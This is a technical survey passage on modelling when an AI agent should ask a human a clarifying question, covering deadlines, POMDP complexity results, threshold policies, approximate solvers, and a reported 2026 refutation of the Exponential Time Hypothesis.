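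### Guesses, errors and unknown probabilities

Unlike in transfer-of-control strategies, where the agent can eventually decide alone, each agent in this model must obtain the missing fact before it can finish. The calculation therefore includes neither the harm from a mistake nor the value of an answer. With a submission fee of 60, the agent still asks after six failed searches, however trivial the detail. In the running example, no answer is worth more than 9, so an agent facing such a fee should act on A.

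The model also leaves out the decline in an answer's value that Gulati and colleagues measured, because its agents never work from a wrong assumption.

In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct. In practice, the agent could find an outdated order and stop looking, or get an answer from a hasty human who is right only 80 percent of the time. A search that returns the wrong fact is especially harmful if it leads the agent to withdraw a question that would have exposed the error.

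The controller also knows the chances that the records contain the fact, that a search will find it and that the human will be available. To test how much errors in these probabilities matter, Wang and colleagues gave the pairwise policy wrong values in 144 four-task portfolios. On average, the policy's cost exceeded the lowest cost by 0.10 percent with the correct values and by at most 0.74 percent with the wrong ones. The largest excess in a single case was 10.3 percent, when the policy underestimated the human's availability by 0.2. With that error, the task-by-task policy did better on average than the pairwise policy.

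People's availability is also less random than in the model. Someone who has just answered one message is likely to answer another, and may deal with several in one sitting. This would give an agent a reason to prepare its questions before the person next checks in.

### What a hard deadline would change

In this model, the penalty for delay is the same in every period, and tasks never expire. With a hard deadline, the decision of when to ask would probably depend on the time left as well as the number of failed searches. This is an inference from the running example, and Wang and colleagues do not prove it.

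Suppose the agent in the running example can make one free search of old reports, which reveals the true reading with probability 0.2. The human replies with probability 0.2 per period, the fee of 3 is due when the agent asks, and waiting is free. If neither source has supplied the answer by the deadline, the agent acts on A. The table gives the expected gain over acting on A immediately.

| Periods left | Ask now and search while waiting | Search first, then ask if still worthwhile |
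|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 3.64 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 5.23 | 5.63 |

Before any search has failed, the agent's best first move depends on how many periods remain. With five or more left, it should search first, because it can spare a period for a chance to avoid the fee. With three or four left, it should ask at once and search while it waits. With one or two left, it should search and then act on its best guess if it finds nothing, because a reply is too unlikely to arrive in time to justify the fee.

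A hard deadline would also change which agent's question the human should answer first. When no search can succeed, the agents have no other work, and delay causes a steady loss, the human should always answer the question with the highest loss from delay. With deadlines, the human may have to answer a less valuable question that expires this period before a more valuable one that can wait.

*Deadline Scheduling as Restless Bandits* (Yu, Xu and Tong, 2016) studies a related problem in which jobs with deadlines, such as charging electric cars, compete for a limited number of processors. A job's slack is the time left before its deadline minus the processing it still needs. With one processor and no randomness, always working on the job with the least slack finishes every job on time whenever that is possible. For random arrivals, Yu, Xu and Tong rank jobs with an index like the one Dahiya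 and colleagues use for robots. They show that this ranking can fall short of the best policy when there are few processors, but the shortfall disappears as the numbers of processors and arriving jobs grow together. This result doesn't cover a group of agents with only one person to ask, so deadlines would probably give the controller another reason to consider the waiting questions together.

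## Which of these models can be solved

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand or with a short program. Real tasks have more possible intentions, more questions and longer horizons. There is strong evidence that no method can solve all POMDPs efficiently, and some versions have been proved unsolvable by any method. Models of when to ask are often much easier to solve, because little is hidden from the agent and it learns only from a few answers.

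### What the hardness theorems cover

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that if the agent always sees the state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If part of the state is hidden and the number of steps is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

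PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning for a limited number of steps belongs to this class because a computer can work through the tree of possible futures one branch at a time and reuse the memory. "Complete" means that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a finite-horizon POMDP, so a fast method for solving these POMDPs would solve them all quickly. Almost nobody expects such a method to exist, but its impossibility is unproven.

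Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in general. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that the 1987 proof ruled out only extremely accurate approximations, but that later proofs extended the result to a fixed margin of error. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed, under a standard assumption, that some optimal policies have no short description, so an agent might be unable to store such a policy even if it had already been computed.

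Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. This holds whether the agent maximizes total, discounted or average reward. A hard deadline makes the question decidable because it leaves only finitely many plans to compare.

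Their abstract extends the result to approximation, but that extension can't cover discounted rewards because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a long enough finite horizon approximates the discounted value as closely as desired. With a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs between −20 and 20, everything after step N changes the value by at most 200 × 0.9^N, so planning 94 steps ahead gives the value to within 0.01. No algorithm can always decide whether the exact value lies just above the threshold or exactly on it, but that hardly matters to an agent deciding whether to send an email.

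These theorems describe the hardest problems in each class. They don't imply that any particular model of asking is hard.

### Counting plans and counting beliefs

The number of complete plans (policy trees) for H steps is A raised to the power (O^H − 1)/(O − 1), where A is the number of actions and O is the number of possible observations, which must be at least 2. With four actions and two observations, there are 64 plans for two steps, 16,384 for three and about 1.07 billion for four.

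The running example has fewer plans because acting ends the task. With no questions left, the agent has three plans: act on A, act on B or leave the task undone. With one more question available, it can also ask and then follow one of the shorter plans after each of the two replies, so N plans become 3 + N².

| Questions allowed | Possible plans | Plans that are best at some belief | Beliefs reachable from 0.7 |
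|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 147 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 21,612 | 9 | 7 |

With ten questions, the number of possible plans has 555 digits. But, as in Wald's test, the agent's belief depends only on how many more times it has received one reply than the other, so it can reach only 21 beliefs. Working backward through them takes a fraction of a second.

Most plans aren't best at any belief, so Kaelbling and colleagues discard them and build longer plans only from the rest. For two questions, that means checking 3 + 5² = 28 plans instead of 147. In the worst case, the number of remaining plans still grows too quickly for this to work.

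### When only the reward is uncertain

Planning with hidden information is hardest when the agent's actions change the hidden state. Planning around an ambiguous instruction is usually simpler, because the agent's actions have the same effects whichever meaning the human intended, and the agent learns about that meaning only from the human's answers.

In that case, the agent can plan between answers as if nothing were hidden. Let b(θ) be its probability for candidate reward θ. The expected payoff of a fixed policy is

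Σ b(θ) × E[Σ R_θ(x_t, a_t)] = E[Σ R_b(x_t, a_t)],

where x_t and a_t are the situation and action at step t, and R_b is the payoff averaged over the belief. The two sides are equal because θ affects the payoffs but not the sequence of situations. Cohn and colleagues conclude that finding the best policy under a fixed belief is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process, as long as the average payoff is easy to compute.

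The agent then needs one such calculation for every belief its questions could produce. Suppose it can ask up to three of five questions, each at most once, and each has three possible answers. If the answers are independent given the true reward, their order doesn't matter. There are 5 × 3 = 15 possible sets of answers after one question, 10 × 9 = 90 after two and 10 × 27 = 270 after three. Including the starting belief, that makes at most 376 beliefs.

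With 1,000 visible situations and 20 periods, the agent must compute about 7.5 million values, each by comparing a few actions. An ordinary laptop can do this quickly. If replies can take up to five periods and only one question can be open at a time, the agent must also track which question is open and for how long, which makes the calculation at most 26 times larger.

The number of candidate rewards hardly affects this count, since the agent can reach only as many beliefs as there are sets of answers. Covering every conceivable belief would take much more computation. With ten candidate rewards, a grid that records each probability to the nearest hundredth has about 4 trillion points.

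The number of possible sets of answers grows quickly with the number of questions. If the agent can ask ten out of a hundred questions, there are more than 10¹⁸. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees Is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proved that it is hard even to find the order of yes-or-no tests that identifies an unknown object with the fewest tests on average. So when the agent is uncertain only about the reward, planning the work between questions is easy, but choosing the questions can be hard.

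Cohn and colleagues avoid much of this by planning only one question ahead. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of beliefs that could follow that question and the number of situations the agent could reach before the reply. They reduce it further by grouping similar beliefs.

The simplification also fails if the agent learns about the reward from its work, for example when the client reacts to a draft. The agent must then update its belief after task actions as well as after answers. With two candidate rewards, the problem is still manageable. Golowich and colleagues mention the case of two decision processes that differ only in their rewards, where the hidden information reduces to one number and a grid of beliefs works well.

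### Clocks and budgets

A deadline and a limit on questions each add a counter to the state, but the agent can see both counters, so it needs no belief over them. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues show how much this helps, using the example of an underwater robot with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. A belief over every combination needs 12,500 probabilities. If the robot can measure depth and orientation accurately, it needs a belief over only the 100 positions, with a separate set of plans for each of the 125 combinations of depth and orientation.

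Suppose the running example has ten possible values for the periods left and six for the questions left. With the two readings, that makes 120 states. A general-purpose solver that ignores what the agent can see would handle beliefs with 120 probabilities. A solver that uses the counters handles 60 problems, each with a belief of one number. Doubling the number of periods doubles the number of problems but doesn't make any of them harder. The time since the agent asked can be handled the same way because the agent can observe it too.

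Ong and colleagues also treat some quantities as visible even though the agent knows them only approximately. For example, an agent that knows a deadline to within a few minutes could plan as if it knew the exact time. This never underestimates the agent's payoff, because the real agent has less information than the model assumes. They suggest that the agent keep the remaining uncertainty in its belief and average the precomputed values over that belief when it chooses each action.

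Visible counters don't help when several agents share one person, because every combination of the agents' separate tasks is a different state. Wang and colleagues therefore used a pairwise approximation.

### When thresholds are enough

With two possible readings, the belief is a single number, the probability of one of them, so the state of a stopping problem is just that number and the time left. Frazier and Yu's grid had only 60,000 entries. The solution is usually a pair of thresholds on the belief for each period.

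Sometimes the policy is even simpler. Kaelbling and colleagues solved a discounted version of the tiger problem, in which an agent listens at two doors before opening one. If the agent starts out believing the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Its controller can be a simple counter that doesn't track probabilities. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time instead of 85, the required lead rises from two to five. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general limit on how large such a controller might have to be.

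Even with two readings, there may be more than one region where the agent should ask. Suppose replies in the running example are right 70 percent of the time and the fee is 2. The agent should ask if its belief in A is between 0.294 and 0.385 or between 0.615 and 0.706. Between these two intervals, it should leave the task undone. At a belief of 0.65, one favourable reply makes acting on A clearly worthwhile. At 0.5, a favourable reply raises the belief only to 0.7, which isn't worth the fee. An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain enough would therefore ask at 0.5, where it should leave the task undone.

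With three or more candidate rewards, the belief is no longer a point on a line, and thresholds become curves or surfaces. Lovejoy's *Some Monotonicity Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (1987) gives conditions that preserve some order. In outline:

- The hidden states have a natural order, such as how much a client would mind an unapproved purchase.
- Higher answers are evidence for higher states. For any two answers, the probability of the higher one divided by that of the lower one never falls as the state rises.
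- If the hidden state can change, a higher state now is evidence in the same sense for a higher state later. A fixed preference meets this condition automatically.
- Payoffs change in only one direction as the state rises.

One belief is higher than another if the ratio of its probabilities to the other's never falls as the state rises. Under these conditions, the best achievable payoff also changes in only one direction as the belief rises.

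Krishnamurthy's textbook *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses conditions of this kind for problems with one way to stop. If a further condition holds on how the advantage of stopping changes with the state, a single curve separates the beliefs at which the agent should stop from those at which it should continue. The best action changes at most once along any straight line of beliefs that ends in certainty about the highest state. A designer can then approximate the curve with a straight line and adjust that line in simulation, instead of calculating the best action for every belief.

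These results suit an agent deciding whether it has enough evidence to go ahead with a purchase, but not one that must choose between fiscal, calendar and academic quarters, because those have no natural order.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

Chow and Robbins described a class of stopping problems, the monotone case, in which one-step rules like those discussed earlier are optimal. A problem is monotone if, once the agent reaches a state where stopping now is at least as good as continuing for exactly one more step and then stopping, the same is true of every state it can reach afterward.

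The proof works backward from a final step. Suppose that at the next step it is best to stop anywhere in the set. An agent in the set now will still be in it after one more step and will stop then, which is no better than stopping now. Outside the set, taking one more step is better than stopping, so the agent should continue. Without a final step, the theorem needs extra conditions to ensure that the agent can't gain by putting off the decision forever.

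Waiting for a reply from an increasingly impatient client is a monotone problem. The harm from waiting another period keeps rising while the expected benefit stays the same, so once the harm exceeds the benefit, it always will. An agent that compares only the next period's harm and benefit therefore sets the same time limit as one that plans the entire wait. Repeated searches of the same records can also be monotone, because each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed.

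Problems that involve repeatedly questioning an unreliable human often aren't monotone, because a reply can make the agent less certain. The tiger problem shows how badly a one-step rule can do in such cases. In one version, the agent must eventually open a door, which ends the task. As before, the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for each time the agent listens. The agent is 85 percent sure where the tiger is.

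| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Open the better door now | −6.5 |
| Listen once, then open | −7.5 |
| Listen up to twice, then open | 2.1 |
| Listen until one side leads by two | 5.0 |

A one-step rule opens the door at once, because a single contrary sound would only bring the belief back to even, where switching doors would be no better. But at an even belief it would be well worth listening again, and the one-step rule ignores that option. The contrary sound would take the agent out of the set of states in which stopping seems best, so the problem isn't monotone. Looking two steps ahead avoids the mistake here, though other problems may require a longer search.

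### Approximate solvers

When exact planning is too slow, the most common alternative is a point-based solver, which computes good plans only for a sample of beliefs. At each sampled belief, the solver compares combinations of an available action and a plan already found for the agent to follow afterward, and keeps the best one. According to Ong and colleagues, such methods have solved some POMDPs with hundreds of states in seconds.

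Since each stored value is the payoff of an actual plan, a point-based solver never overestimates what the agent can achieve, apart from rounding. For a finite horizon, the answer is exact if the agent can reach only a few beliefs and the solver samples all of them, as with the 21 beliefs in the running example with ten questions.

In *Point-based Value Iteration* (2003), Pineau, Gordon and Thrun proved a limit on the error from using only a sample of beliefs to solve larger problems. Let δ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If r is the range of payoffs per step and γ is the discount factor, the error is at most rδ/(1 − γ)². With r = 30, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 30, which is too loose to help choose between asking and acting. To reduce it to 0.3, the solver would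 have to sample beliefs densely enough to bring δ down to 0.0001.

Calculating an upper limit for the specific problem gives a more useful guarantee. The best achievable payoff is a convex function of the belief, so a straight line between its values at two beliefs never lies below it. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) uses an upper limit of this kind alongside the lower limit from the stored plans. Its solver can stop when the two limits are close enough at the starting belief. If the guaranteed payoff from asking now is above the upper limit for acting now, the agent can safely ask without knowing either value exactly.

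Monte Carlo solvers instead simulate possible futures from the current belief and spend more simulations on actions that have done well so far. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), Silver and Veness proved that their solver, POMCP, approaches the best achievable value as the number of simulations increases. POMCP needs only a simulator of the task and the human's replies, so it can handle a very large number of states. But an agent with two seconds to decide can't use the proof to work out how close it is to the best achievable value.

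Solvers that plan by simulation can undervalue questions, because they often estimate the value of a new situation by choosing random actions from there on. In the running example, an agent that asks and then picks one of the three acts at random earns an average of −3.33 − 3 = −6.33, compared with 1 for acting on A. The estimate reflects the question's benefit only after the solver has run enough simulations to find which act to choose after each reply. A designer can avoid this problem by having the simulated agent take its best act after an answer.

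A designer can also consider only simple policies, such as "ask until one reading leads by two". *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that restricting the search to policies with short descriptions makes the general problem easier, moving it from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. Researchers still don't expect a fast method for every problem in NP^PP. But a designer who has only one number to set, such as the required lead or a time limit, can try the plausible values.

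### Informative observations

Golowich and colleagues looked for a condition under which planning is provably easier even if the hidden state keeps changing. They require every observation to be informative. For any two beliefs, the observation probabilities they imply must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. Both differences are sums of absolute differences in probability, and γ here measures informativeness, not discounting.

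The hasty human's replies meet this condition with γ = 0.6. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.5 in A differ by 0.4, summed over both options. The probability of the reply "A" is 0.62 under the first belief and 0.5 under the second, so the predicted replies differ by 0.24, summed the same way, which is 0.6 times the difference in beliefs.

With informative observations, an agent that starts with the wrong belief tends to correct it exponentially fast, and what happened long ago stops mattering. It can therefore choose well using only its most recent actions and observations. For S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, the method finds a policy within ε of the best in time

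H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. Comparing every possible history takes about (OA)^H steps, so the method replaces the horizon in the exponent with its logarithm. This is called quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, extended the result to agents that must first learn how the world works.

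An agent that asks only occasionally doesn't meet the condition. In a period without a question, its observation is the same whichever reading is true, so γ is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds. An agent that remembered only its last few steps could also forget an answer it still needed. A yes-or-no question about ten candidate rewards doesn't meet the condition even if the agent asks it in every period, because the condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a version that counts information over several steps would be enough.

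The guarantee is also far from practical. In the detailed proof, the error bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, so at γ = 0.6 it takes about 6 trillion steps to halve. Actual beliefs may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do much better than quasipolynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. It holds if no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, meaning that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n.

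The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a planning problem. In each of many trials, the environment secretly picks a clause, and the agent assigns values to the variables one block at a time. At each step, it sees the full state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. If one assignment satisfies every clause, the agent can use it in every trial and score 1. If none does, the agent will sometimes go through a whole trial without learning the clause, and any assignment then has a chance of failing. With enough trials, its expected score is at most 1/2. A fast enough planner could tell these cases apart and so solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

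OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI models to refute the hypothesis in October 2026, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. A version of OpenAI's proof has been checked in the proof language Lean, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues has therefore lost its support, as has their related claim that planning remains hard if observations only have to distinguish every pair of states, instead of every pair of beliefs.

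The translation from 3-SAT to planning is still valid, however, and a weaker assumption can replace the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Given the sizes in the proof, a polynomial-time planner for a fixed γ would solve 3-SAT in about exp(c√n) time for some constant c. For a million variables, ignoring constants, the exponent is about 270,000 for the new algorithm and 1,000 for the planner-based one. If 3-SAT can't be solved that fast, planning with informative observations still can't be done in polynomial time.

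The refutation doesn't provide a faster planner either, because the proof translates 3-SAT into planning and not the reverse. The older PSPACE-completeness and undecidability theorems still hold, since they never depended on the hypothesis.
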